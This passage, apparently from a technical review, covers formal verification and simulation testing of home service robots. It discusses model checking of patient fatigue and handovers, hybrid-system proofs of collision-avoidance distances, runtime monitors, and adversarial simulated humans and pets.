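where *t* is the walking time and λ depends on the patient. When they rest, it falls again. The robot stopped and started at random, whatever the patient's condition. The chance that the patient would pass out while the robot was moving was negligible in the first five minutes and above 90% after two hours. The researchers concluded that such a robot should monitor how tired the patient is.

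*Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, describes a second model, in which the robot stops when the patient's fatigue exceeds 0.9 and waits for them to recover. The patient also has a simple form of free will. They may ignore an instruction, and at regular intervals the model draws a random number that can make them start or stop walking without being told to, but they can't choose a different route.

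| Patient | Walking speed | Exhausted after walking for | Chance of reaching the doctor's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and healthy | 18 cm/s | 23 minutes | 72–82% within 5 minutes |
| Older and healthy | 8 cm/s | 14 minutes | 80–90% within 5 minutes |
| Severe respiratory disease | 5 cm/s | 4.6 minutes | under 10% within about 17 minutes |

The third patient fails because the robot protects them by stopping to let them rest. In one simulation, the pair walked for 200 seconds, rested for 1,000, walked for another 200 and had to stop again before reaching the office. This tells the designer that the patient needs a wheelchair or a closer room, without a real patient having to collapse. Oddly, the older patient did slightly better than the young one despite walking less than half as fast.

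The fatigue figures are less reliable than they look because the formula never quite reaches 1, so the time until exhaustion depends on which level the modeller counts as exhausted. No patient would notice the difference between fatigue levels of about 0.99 and 0.999, but it explains why, for the same λ of 0.005 per second, the first paper gives about 15 minutes and the second gives 23.

### Predictions compared with a real robot

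In *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (2023), Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues compared such predictions with 337 runs of a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The runs took about 64 hours. In one scenario the robot led a young, healthy person to a cupboard, and in another it followed an older or sick person there. The table shows how often the pair finished within various time limits.

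| Scenario | Time limit | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 75 s | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Robot leads | 50 s | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Robot leads | 40 s | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Robot follows | 38 s | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Robot follows | 33 s | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The largest gap was 6.7 percentage points. In a third scenario, the robot started with 2.5 minutes of battery life, but the drive to the charger took 3.5 minutes. The model correctly predicted that every run would fail.

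The agreement is good, but the test was not very strict. The observed 50% has a margin of error of 10 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate error in the model. More importantly, the robot was real but the people were simulated, and the software that controlled them came from the same model as the predictions. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the model represents real people accurately. The runs are still decent evidence for the models of the robot's movement and battery.

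Data from real patients could improve the human model. *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, 2021) proposes a learning algorithm that updates the model from recorded runs. A later study, *Analyzing the Impact of Human Errors on Interactive Service Robotic Scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues), adds human error, which matters more than fatigue for safety in many homes.

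Simulated runs can also miss rare events. The 2023 study needed at most 395 runs for each prediction. A dangerous sequence that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 67% chance of not appearing in 395 runs. Statistical model checking is therefore suitable for estimating how often lunch arrives on time, but checking for rare collisions calls for a complete search or simulations designed to find them.

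### When the robot is wrong about the room

In the toy model, the robot's rule uses the dog's true position. A real robot may fail to detect a black dog under the table, so the model needs another variable for the robot's estimate of the dog's position. If the estimate can differ from the true position, even the weakened property fails, because the robot may drive into a kitchen that it has wrongly classified as empty.

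Webster and colleagues wrote their properties in terms of what the robot believes, so their models can represent sensor errors. But they assumed perfect sensors, so the robot believed everything that was true. Allowing any sensor to be wrong at any time would make most useful properties false. A more practical approach is to limit the errors, for example by assuming that the robot overlooks the dog for at most two steps in a row. Someone then has to measure whether the actual camera stays within that limit.

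### When the model differs from the code

A proof about a model applies to the robot only if the two behave alike. Dixon reports that understanding how Care-O-bot selects its behaviours took a lot of close work with the developers. The team learned only later that behaviours of equal priority can interrupt each other, which the model didn't allow. If several behaviours of equal priority are due, the robot picks one at random, but the model always picks the same one. In the model, each action takes one step, so driving to the living room takes as long as changing the colour of a light, and the drive always succeeds.

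The team did find a small bug in the robot's rules, a flag with the wrong value, by reading the rules before running any search. This is common with formal methods, because people who have to write down exactly what each rule does notice mistakes that casual readers miss.

Automatic translation removes some of the copying errors. A colleague of Dixon's wrote a program, CRutoN, that turns the robot's rule database into input for NuSMV. This would also make it possible to check a new rule for conflicts as the user enters it. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) translate in the other direction, generating code for the robot from the model. Either way, the proof does not cover the navigation software, the drivers or the motors.

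### Language models as authors and as part of the robot

Besides translating a user's instructions, a language model could draft the properties to check and the rules of the model being checked, which would save engineers much of this work. But a formula it drafts may hold without showing that the robot meets the requirement. Suppose it turns a requirement for the toy flat into "if the robot is in the kitchen and nobody has asked for food, it eventually goes to the table". The model checker reports that this holds, but only because the robot is never in the kitchen without a request. The formula would hold whatever came after "eventually". An engineer can catch this by also checking whether the "if" part can ever be true.

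If a language model mistranslated one requirement in 20 (an illustrative figure), a list of 30 would have a 79% chance of containing at least one mistake. An incorrect formula that fails does little harm because people can use the counterexample to find the mistake, but they have no reason to recheck an incorrect formula that holds.

A vision-language-action model, the kind of neural network that runs some robots, has no equivalent of Care-O-bot's 31 rules, which a person can read and translate. Engineers can still check the ordinary software around the network by modelling the network, like the dog, as something that may take any available action at any step. If the robot stays out of the kitchen whatever the network does, it will also stay out with every future version of the network. This method can't prove that the robot will deliver lunch, because the modelled network may also do nothing.

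All of these decision models also divide the home into rooms or squares and time into steps, or leave out most of what the arm does. They can show that a robot won't set off for the kitchen while the dog is there, but not that a robot already moving at 0.25 metres per second will stop before it reaches the dog. That requires a proof about speeds, distances and braking.

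## Can collision avoidance be proved for a moving robot?

Collision avoidance can be proved for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, provided that its brakes and sensors work as specified and nobody around it moves faster than an assumed top speed. The proof is about a hybrid model, which combines a program's decisions with differential equations that describe how quantities such as position and speed change over time. Unlike a search through a decision model, a proof about a hybrid model can cover every position, speed and moment.

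### A proof for one robot and one wall

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, start with a toy example. A robot drives straight at something that stands still, such as a wall, *d* metres away. It makes a decision at least once every *T* seconds, and each time it has two options:

- go: if *d* ≥ *TV*, choose any speed *v* from 0 to *V*
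- stop: set *v* to 0

Until the next decision, it drives at the chosen speed and the distance shrinks at the rate *v*, which the model expresses as *d*′ = −*v*. The property to prove is:

*d* ≥ 0 → [((go ∪ stop); drive)∗] *d* ≥ 0

Here ∪ means "or", the semicolon means "and then", ∗ means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". This notation comes from differential dynamic logic, a formal language for hybrid models.

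If the robot stops, *d* stays the same. It goes only if *d* is at least *TV*, and it can cover at most *TV* before its next decision, so *d* can't fall below zero. Every round that starts with *d* ≥ 0 therefore ends with *d* ≥ 0, however many rounds there are. Logicians call such a property an invariant.

If the robot's top speed *V* is 0.25 metres per second and the time *T* between its decisions is 0.2 seconds, it has to stop once it is less than 5 cm from the wall. The proof holds for all values of *V* and *T*, so an engineer who fits a faster motor only has to put in the new top speed. But the proof assumes that the robot can stop instantly and that nothing else moves.

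### Four meanings of "safe"

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) added braking, steering and moving obstacles. In each round of its main model, the obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to a limit. The robot then brakes, stays where it is, or, provided a distance condition holds, picks a new curve and accelerates. Both then move according to the equations of motion until the robot's next decision. The model doesn't specify how the robot picks its curve, so the result applies to any navigation software that satisfies the condition.

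No proof can rule out every collision, because a person can always walk into a robot that is standing still. The researchers therefore distinguish four kinds of safety.

| Kind of safety | What the robot has to do | Assumptions about people, pets and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Never touch anything | Nothing else moves |
| Passive | Be at rest whenever a collision occurs | They have a known top speed |
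| Passive friendly | Also leave others enough room to stop | They also have a known reaction time and braking ability |
| Passive orientation | Be at rest in any collision with something it could see when it chose its curve, and stay within the area it could see | They have a known top speed, and anything outside the robot's view keeps out of its way |

### How far away must the dog be?

For passive safety, the robot may accelerate only if its distance from the dog is greater than

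*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

where *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking rate, *A* its maximum acceleration, *V* the dog's top speed and *ε* the longest time between two decisions.

The condition follows from an invariant. While the robot is moving, the gap must always exceed *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is the distance the dog can run while the robot brakes. If the robot accelerates until its next decision, its speed rises to *v* + *Aε*, and the gap shrinks by up to *vε* + *Aε*²/2 + *Vε*. The remaining gap must still satisfy the invariant at the new speed, so the condition adds this shrinkage to the gap required at that speed.

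The table uses the earlier values for the robot in the flat: a speed of 0.25 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s². It also assumes that the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Chair | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Dog running at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's braking distance | 3 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Other party's movement while the robot brakes | 0 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm |
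| Movement of both before the next decision | 5 cm | 37 cm | 45 cm |
| Extra distance in case the robot accelerates | 9 cm | 41 cm | 49 cm |
| Total | 17 cm | 121 cm | 147 cm |

Without the acceleration row, the total for the dog is 98 cm, the same as the engineers' protective separation distance before they allow for sensor errors. The proof shows that this distance is also enough on curves and after any number of decisions. The acceleration row is needed because the robot could reach 0.45 metres per second before it next checks the gap. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses, so a robot that keeps its speed constant needs only the 98 cm.

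The model measures the gap along two perpendicular axes and uses the larger value, which simplifies the algebra. If the dog is diagonally in front of the robot, the robot may therefore keep up to 41% more distance than necessary, about 2.1 metres instead of 1.47.

Numbers from a proved formula can still be copied wrongly. A table in the same article gives 0.61 metres as the safe distance when robot and obstacle both move at 1 metre per second, but the proved formula gives 1.70 metres for the same values. The table appears to repeat the figures for stationary obstacles. A designer who relied on it would leave little more than a third of the necessary distance.

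### Slippery floors and inaccurate sensors

The basic condition assumes that the robot measures its position and speed exactly and that its brakes always work as specified. Three further theorems each relax one of these assumptions. The error sizes in this table are illustrative.

| Error | Change to the condition | Gap for the running dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 147 cm |
| Robot's position is off by up to 10 cm | Add 10 cm | 157 cm |
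| Robot's measured speed is off by up to 0.1 m/s | Add 0.1 m/s to the measured speed | 174 cm |
| Brakes may have only half their usual effect | Halve *b* | 247 cm |

Weak brakes matter most because they give the dog more time to run. A robot that might cross a wet kitchen floor should therefore use the braking rate it can achieve on wet tiles. The robot would also have the other two errors at the same time, so it needs a theorem that combines all three.

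### A robot that stops in a doorway

Suppose a robot is in a doorway when someone carrying a laundry basket comes round the corner. The robot stops before they touch, but the person then falls over it. The robot is still passively safe, because it was at rest when the person hit it. Mitsch and colleagues point out that passive safety even allows a robot to stop where the other party can no longer avoid a collision.

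Passive friendly safety addresses this by adding the other party's stopping distance, *V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + *τV*, to the required gap, where *τ* is their reaction time and *b*ₒ the rate at which they can slow down. Someone who walks at 1.6 metres per second, reacts within half a second and slows down at 2 m/s² needs 1.44 metres to stop, which increases the gap from 1.21 to 2.65 metres. If they take a full second to react and slow down at only 1 m/s², the gap has to be 4.09 metres, which is longer than many kitchens. But if this second person never walks faster than 0.8 metres per second, 1.81 metres is enough. A robot that knows who lives in the flat could therefore satisfy passive friendly safety and still move around.

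Even a friendly robot protects only people who notice it and try to stop. Under the definition, anyone who doesn't do so is to blame for the collision. That may be fair between two vehicles, but someone stepping back from a sink can't see the robot behind them, so assuming a longer reaction time wouldn't protect them. A home robot should have a separate rule against waiting in doorways or close behind people.

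Passive orientation safety gives others even more responsibility, because they must keep out of the robot's blind spot. This suits a road with lanes, where drivers can tell which way a robot is facing, but a dog doesn't know to do it. The requirement that the robot stop within the area it can see is more useful in a home. With a 120-degree camera, a curve with a radius of 50 cm stays in view for 105 cm, and the robot needs only 17 cm to stop. A curve with a radius of 5 cm leaves the camera's view after about 10 cm, so the robot may not take it at this speed.

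### What the theorem covers

The theorem for passive safety is that if the robot starts at rest, it is at rest in every collision in every possible run of the model. Further theorems cover a dog that changes direction any number of times between the robot's decisions, and any number of people and animals, each with their own top speed. A door frame can then have a top speed of zero, which allows the robot to drive much faster in narrow spaces. In one of the article's examples, a robot 25 cm from the nearest obstacle may drive at 0.61 metres per second if the obstacle can't move, but at only 0.12 metres per second if the obstacle could move at 1 metre per second.

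The researchers used the theorem prover KeYmaera, software that builds a proof from a small set of logical rules. It completed 85% of the steps automatically, while people supplied the key ideas, such as the invariants. The result is about as certain as mathematics gets, but the model covers only a robot driving on a flat surface and leaves out arms, carried objects and falls. It also treats the robot as a single point, so engineers have to enlarge every obstacle by the robot's shape, including its arm when extended.

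A robot that never moves is also passively safe, so Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot following their rules can reach its goal. On a straight path with nothing in the way, it always arrives before a deadline that they can calculate. With the values above, it covers six metres in at most 24.7 seconds. They also proved that a robot can get through a crossing with a moving obstacle, but they had to assume that the obstacle never stops, which fails if, for example, a dog falls asleep in a kitchen doorway.

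### Checking the assumptions while the robot drives

A real floor may be more slippery than the one in the model, and a real dog may be faster. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) handles such mismatches with ModelPlex, which derives a runtime monitor from the model. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a requirement or an assumption still holds.

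A ModelPlex monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and checks whether the model allows the change. If the model's top speed for the dog is 2 metres per second and the dog has moved 60 cm in 0.2 seconds, which is 3 metres per second, the monitor triggers a fallback such as braking. The monitor also checks each command before it reaches the motors and blocks, for example, any acceleration that would break the distance condition. A second proof shows that these checks follow from the model, so engineers don't have to trust that somebody chose the right ones.

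Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain why such a monitor can't just check the property that matters, such as a minimum distance. An ordinary program can halt when it detects an error, but a robot can't undo a movement that has made a collision inevitable. TIAGo's 20 cm rule has this weakness, whereas a derived monitor would make the robot brake while the dog was still about a metre away.

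How much the fallback guarantees depends on what went wrong. If the navigation software issues a bad command, the monitor replaces it before it takes effect and the proof still applies, but the monitor detects a broken assumption about the surroundings only after the fact. Suppose the engineers assumed that nothing near the robot would move faster than 1.6 metres per second, and a dog lying 1.3 metres away jumps up and runs at 2. The robot was allowed to accelerate because it needed only 1.21 metres of clearance under that assumption, but it actually needed 1.47. Even if it brakes at its next decision, it will still be moving when they collide. If the dog starts running from 4 metres away, the robot has plenty of time to stop.

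Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, designed a monitor for this one assumption. It stops a simulated delivery robot when an obstacle exceeds the assumed top speed. In a home, it would be better to start with a high limit, since a limit that is too high only makes the robot take longer to finish its task.

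Measurement errors make these checks less precise. If each measured position can be off by 5 cm, a dog that hasn't moved can seem to have moved 10 cm in 0.2 seconds, a speed of half a metre per second. The monitor has to allow for this error to avoid repeatedly stopping the robot for no reason, but it may then miss a dog that is running half a metre per second too fast. Mitsch and Platzer extend ModelPlex to include such tolerances. Their monitors also have to infer quantities that no sensor measures, such as how much the wheels slip.

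### The dog that no sensor detects

If the laser scanner misses a black dog under the table, its measurements describe an empty kitchen, which the model allows. The robot's speed and position change as expected, every check passes, and the robot drives into the dog. The allowance for sensor error doesn't help, because it covers a dog that is 5 cm from its measured position, not a dog that is missing from the data. The same applies to a person lying on the floor below the scanner's beam.

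If the dog then runs out from under the table 40 cm in front of the robot, the monitor makes the robot brake, but the robot needed at least 98 cm to stop in time. A monitor therefore cannot replace better sensors, low speed and soft padding.

A trial with a small wheeled robot, the GoPiGo3, shows how common missed detections can be. The robot had a top speed of 0.25 metres per second and made a decision about every 0.2 seconds, much like the robot in the flat. The researchers had it drive straight at an obstacle 75 cm away, using a deliberately faulty program that sped up near the obstacle, and the monitor overrode the program in time. The robot's distance sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. If misses were independent, two in a row would happen about once in 280 pairs of readings, but a dark coat that reflects little light could cause one miss after another.

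### From a toy robot to driving software

Bohrer and colleagues describe a robot that moves in a straight line and directly controls its speed as overly simplistic. In 2019 they studied a simulated car that accelerates and follows curves. They proved that if the car is within a set tolerance of its next waypoint, it obeys the speed limit there. They also derived a monitor with a chain of proofs that extends to the machine code. Several unverified controllers then drove the car around three courses.

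There were no safety violations. The controllers' commands failed the monitor's checks at most 4.7% of the time, but the check on the car's physical movement failed between 4% and 66% of the time, depending on the controller and the course. The highest rate occurred on wide curves at almost 30 metres per second. The proof does not apply when this check fails, so the absence of violations during those periods is only test evidence. A home robot moves at about a hundredth of that speed and would probably fit its model much better.

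*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies a similar model to Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles. In simulated drives, the vehicle reached its target points to within 0.2 to 0.4 metres. This is encouraging because people use Autoware on real roads, but even an error of 0.2 metres would be too large for the narrow doorways of a flat. The proof is about following a planned path, so the planner still has to choose one that avoids pedestrians. Ishii also ran the checks on recorded data after each drive, when they could no longer trigger a stop.

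The same logic may soon cover safety filters. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) adds proof rules for control barrier functions, which some filters use to limit a robot's commands. Under these rules, the barrier value stays positive if it never shrinks faster than a simpler quantity that stays positive. The next step is to build the rules into KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

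Neural networks fit into this approach fairly easily because a monitor, like a safety filter, checks only the commands they output. Arms are harder to model because every joint moves differently and the elbow can hit someone while the gripper is far from them.

All these proofs use braking as the fallback, which is a more basic problem for legged robots. If a humanoid took a full second to stop from 0.25 metres per second, its braking rate would be 0.25 m/s², and the gap for the running dog would grow from 98 cm to about 2.6 metres even at constant speed. The proof would also require that the humanoid can stop without falling from every state it can reach, which Long and colleagues' stopping controller did not achieve even in simulation.

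## What do simulated tests with modelled people and pets find?

A proof about a braking rule doesn't show that TIAGo's 265 lines of code implement the rule. Engineers could run the code on the physical robot, but the most important tests could hurt somebody. In a simulator, they can run the same code with a modelled dog going under the wheels and repeat the test many times.

The simulator replaces only the robot's body and its surroundings. Many of the studies below use Gazebo, a program that calculates how objects move, collide and fall. It sends artificial sensor readings to the robot's control code, which sends back commands that move the simulated robot.

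### How a model of a person produces a test

The control code responds to what people do, so the tests have to simulate some human behaviour. In the handover task, the robot BERT2 passes table legs to someone assembling a table. The person asks for a leg, waits for BERT2 to hold it out and says that they are ready. Three sensors then check whether the person is looking at the leg (gaze), pulling on it (pressure) and holding it (location). BERT2 should let go only if all three readings are positive.

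*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) describes writing such tests in two stages. A generator first lists what the person does, and a second program fills in the details at random within set ranges.

| Abstract step | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Activate the robot | Gives a voice command for 5 seconds |
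| Wait for the robot's signal | Waits for up to 60 seconds |
| Tell the robot they are ready | Gives another voice command for 2 seconds |
| Look at the object | Moves their head to a random pose within set limits |

The simplest generator picks the simulated person's steps at random. This takes little work, but the person rarely does everything in the right order, so few tests reach the point where the robot has to let go.

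Another generator uses timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An engineer models the robot, the person and the sensors, and writes a property such as "the robot reaches the table within a minute". A model checker finds a run that satisfies the property. The engineer then removes the robot's part from this run, leaving a script for the person.

A third generator uses belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose plans from their beliefs and goals. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, modelled both the robot and the person as such agents. Once the robot agent believes the person has asked for a leg, it adopts the goal of grabbing one. An extra agent starts each test by giving the others a set of beliefs, for example that the person will ask for two legs and then get bored.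 The researchers also let a learning program choose the beliefs and rewarded it for triggering plans that earlier tests had missed.

The flat also has a dog agent, which can choose whether to collide with TIAGo. A sensor agent sends the dog's position to the robot agent.

### Coverage-driven verification

Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, borrowed the rest of the method from chip design. Coverage is a measure of how much of the code, the requirements or the possible situations a set of tests has exercised. A test bench has four parts:

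- The generator writes the tests.
- The driver passes each step to the simulated person, pet or sensor at the right moment.
- The checker runs a monitor for each requirement alongside the robot's code.
- The coverage collector records what each test has exercised, so that engineers can aim new tests at the gaps.

For example, whenever the code commands BERT2 to close its hand, a monitor reports a failure if the person's hand is within 5 cm of the robot's.

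Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 100 fully random tests and another 100 in which the person always activated the robot. No test produced positive readings from all three sensors, so the monitor that checks whether BERT2 then lets go never triggered, and the researchers learned nothing about that behaviour. Four tests generated from timed automata triggered every monitor. In one of them, the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the limit of 250 millimetres per second.

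The fully random tests were still useful, because in two of the 100, BERT2 closed its hand too close to the person's, which it did in none of the other 104 tests. This is presumably because modelled people who follow the script are less likely to leave a hand in the gripper.

### What happened in the flat

A 2016 comparison by Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested all three generators on both robots. They ran 160 tests per generator for the handover and 50 for the flat, where each test lasted up to 700 seconds. The agents' tests reached the highest code coverage, 92% for the handover and 86% for the flat. Code coverage measures how much of the code ran, but not whether it worked correctly.

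The table shows how many of the 50 tests in the flat broke each requirement.

| Requirement | Random | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food taken from the fridge reaches the table | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| An idle robot goes to the charger or stays there | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| The robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| The robot doesn't stand still for long elsewhere | 36 | 46 | 38 |

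The robot broke the speed limit because the code that drives its base doesn't enforce it. This is a serious fault, since the 20 cm stop rule depends on the robot moving slowly.

The dog was a main cause of the other failures, because once a collision had toppled TIAGo, it couldn't finish the current request or any later one. The monitors recorded this as food that never arrived, a robot that never reached its charger or, most often, a robot that stood still for too long.

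No requirement covered the dog, so no monitor counted collisions with it. The 38 failures in the agents' tests can't replace that count. A robot that correctly stopped for a dog that wouldn't move could still fail for standing still too long, and a collision that left TIAGo upright might not have broken any requirement. The result also doesn't show how often a real dog would be hit, because the dog agent could collide with the robot on purpose.

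The coverage measure had the same gap, because it left out the dog's position. It combined the person's requests with the tasks the robot completed, so a set of tests could have covered every combination without the dog ever lying in the kitchen doorway.

A better requirement would be that the robot is at rest whenever it touches the dog. Gazebo already calculates contacts and speeds, so a monitor for this would be easy to write. The monitor would also distinguish a robot that drives into a sleeping dog from a dog that runs into a parked robot.

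### Which generator found the most faults?

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that agents were the most effective at finding faults, but this conclusion depends on the handover results. In the flat, all three generators exposed failures of all four requirements, and the agents' tests produced the fewest failures in total. The next table shows how many of the 160 handover tests broke each requirement.

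| Requirement | Random | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot decides in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| It releases the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| It keeps hold if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| It always either releases or discards the leg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It doesn't close its hand near the person's | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Its joints turn at less than 0.25 radians per second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

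Only the agents' tests exposed failures of the third requirement, and they found two. The researchers attributed failures of the first three requirements to the robot sometimes not deciding in time whether to release the leg, so these two don't show that it ever let go too early. If all three generators had been equally likely to expose such a failure, the agents' tests would have found both about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that agents are better at finding faults. Random tests were by far the best at exposing the hand that closes too early, which is the fault most likely to injure someone, so a sensible tester would use both methods.

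The agents' clearer advantage is that their models take less time to build. The handover model took about 6 hours with agents and 10.5 with timed automata, and the flat model took 3 hours instead of 5.5.

The bottom row looks better than the 2015 results, when BERT2's hand exceeded 250 millimetres per second in every test. Since then, the researchers had changed the code and the requirement, which now limited the speed of the joints instead of the hand. These limits aren't equivalent. If a shoulder 70 cm from the hand and an elbow 35 cm from it both turn at 0.25 radians per second, the hand can move at about 260 millimetres per second.

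### Checking the simulator against people

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such results hold for a physical robot. The team studied one handover with the probabilistic model checker PRISM, in Gazebo simulations and in trials with ten volunteers. Whenever the results disagreed, they looked for the cause and corrected the models.

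| | Model checking | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate of successful handovers | almost 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | – |

In the first simulation, the robot dropped the object in about a fifth of the runs, while the physical robot dropped it in only 3 of 100 tests. The simulated robot's grip improved after the researchers replaced default values for properties such as mass and material with more realistic ones.

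The PRISM model overestimated how often handovers would succeed. In the model, each sensor was right 95% of the time and the robot could repeat a failed reading until it timed out after 100 seconds, so nearly every handover eventually succeeded. In the trials, a sensor that missed the person's signal usually made the whole handover fail. Allowing only one reading per handover and using error rates from the trials lowered the estimated success rate to 90.0%, and accounting for dropped objects lowered it further to 88.2%.

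The last correction followed a crash in one of 500 simulated runs, when the control code couldn't connect to the program that plans the arm's movements. The crash hadn't appeared in the 100 trials, and a fault that occurs on average once in 500 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100. With the crash included, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.8804 that the robot hands over the object if the person is ready.

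The model was almost bound to agree closely with the trials, so the agreement is limited evidence of its accuracy. The final PRISM figure is the product of four success rates: 0.929 for the pressure sensor, 0.969 for the location sensor, 0.98 for the grip and 0.998 for the software. The first three came from the trials. The trials are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 80% and 93%. The useful results are the faults the researchers found while trying to explain the differences.

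Other disagreements exposed gaps in the tests:

- The volunteers were always ready, so the trials couldn't show whether the robot would wrongly let go of the object.
- The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, so 500 runs didn't test the speed limit for that distance. In the trials, people came that close in 90 handovers, and the robot kept to the limit.
- In simulation, the robot passed all 446 checks that it hands over the object to a person who is ready. In the trials it passed 88 of 98. The simulated monitor had treated the person as ready only if the sensors did, so it couldn't detect a sensor error.

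A monitor for collisions with the dog could have the same flaw. If it used the laser scanner's readings instead of the dog's true position in the simulator, it would miss every collision with a dog the scanner had failed to detect.

Eight of the ten volunteers had experience with robots, none had a relevant disability, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. Seven of the 12 failures happened because the person pulled too gently for the pressure sensor. Someone with weak hands would probably have this problem more often, so the 88% success rate may be too high for the people who most need an assistive robot.

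### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Newer methods use the result of one test to make the next one harder. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put simulated people into six typical factory scenarios and trained them to provoke unsafe situations. This can expose hazards that a safety engineer with a checklist would overlook.

A person who tries to get hurt usually can, for example by running into a parked robot. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) therefore prioritises behaviours that depart least from the normal workflow, since a dangerous situation that follows from one forgotten step is more worrying than one that takes five deliberate mistakes. It also uses a measure of risk to guide its search for hazardous behaviours.

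Companies have begun to use such searches. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, tested the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal. Their search starts with an ordinary scene, such as a doorway, and repeatedly moves, resizes and turns the obstacles to bring the robot closer to them. One experimental navigation program completed only 40.3% of the resulting tests, while a newer one completed 71.2%. The search had tailored these tests to the older program's weaknesses, so the comparison favours the newer one. The manufacturer, ANYbotics, then used the method for six months, and eight of its engineers confirmed in a survey that it had exposed weaknesses manual tests had missed. However, the obstacles stood still, so the results provide little evidence of how the robot would behave around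 a moving dog.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, worked with PAL Robotics, which makes TIAGo. They used GPT-4.1 to write the behaviour of two people moving around a simulated warehouse while a TIAGo base drove past. After each run, GPT-4.1 received the results and revised the people's paths to cause the robot more trouble. This feedback raised the average number of times the robot hit someone from 0.7 to 8.0 on a route close to stacked boxes, but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another route.

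The language model's written scenarios became more varied with feedback, but when the goal was to cause collisions, the resulting movements became less varied on all five routes. A tester who reads the descriptions could therefore overestimate the range of movements tested. The search also favoured scenarios with a smaller average distance between the robot and the nearest object over the whole drive, so a person walking beside the robot for a minute scores better than a person stepping in front of it for half a second, although the second is more dangerous.

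*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes metamorphic testing as a method for tests where nobody can say exactly what the robot should do. The tester changes something in a known way and checks how the result changes. For example, if the tester changes a simulated dog's coat from white to black, the robot should stay at least as far from the dog as before.

### How realistic are the modelled people?

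The simulated people in Wu's warehouse partly follow a social force model, in which they accelerate towards their goals and steer away from obstacles and each other. People modelled this way tend to make room for a robot, but a real person washing up with their back to it doesn't, so a robot that relies on people moving aside can look safer in simulation than it is.

The choice of pedestrian model can change the results considerably. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) tested robots in the same street scenes with three kinds of pedestrian, and success rates differed between them: recorded people, who can't react to the robot, people moved by social forces, and people moved by a neural network. The researchers also replaced the robot with the person who had filmed each video. The simulator counted that person's walk as collision-free in only 72%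 of scenes. Most of the other 28% were presumably ordinary close passes, so the simulator's collision rates are better for comparing robots than for estimating how many people they would hit.

Simulators can now run many crowded scenes at once. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) still lists different body types and support for humanoids as future work. A simulator for homes would also need toddlers, wheelchairs and pets.

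*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write scenes in which a person works with a robot arm, and another model to generate the person's movements. The researchers kept only 786 of 2,000 generated movements, rejecting some, for example, because the person passed through objects or didn't reach the right place. The best robot models completed 53% of tasks when the person showed them what to do, and 50% when the two worked together. When the person got in the way, all three models tested completed only 10%. They nearly always did the steps in the right order, but often failed to give way, keep their distance or resume the task afterwards, which a robot also needs to do around a dog.

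Code coverage is of little use for testing robots that rely on neural networks, because a network runs much the same code whatever the camera records. Testers have to measure which situations they have covered instead, and a situation involving a dog is included only if someone thinks to list it.

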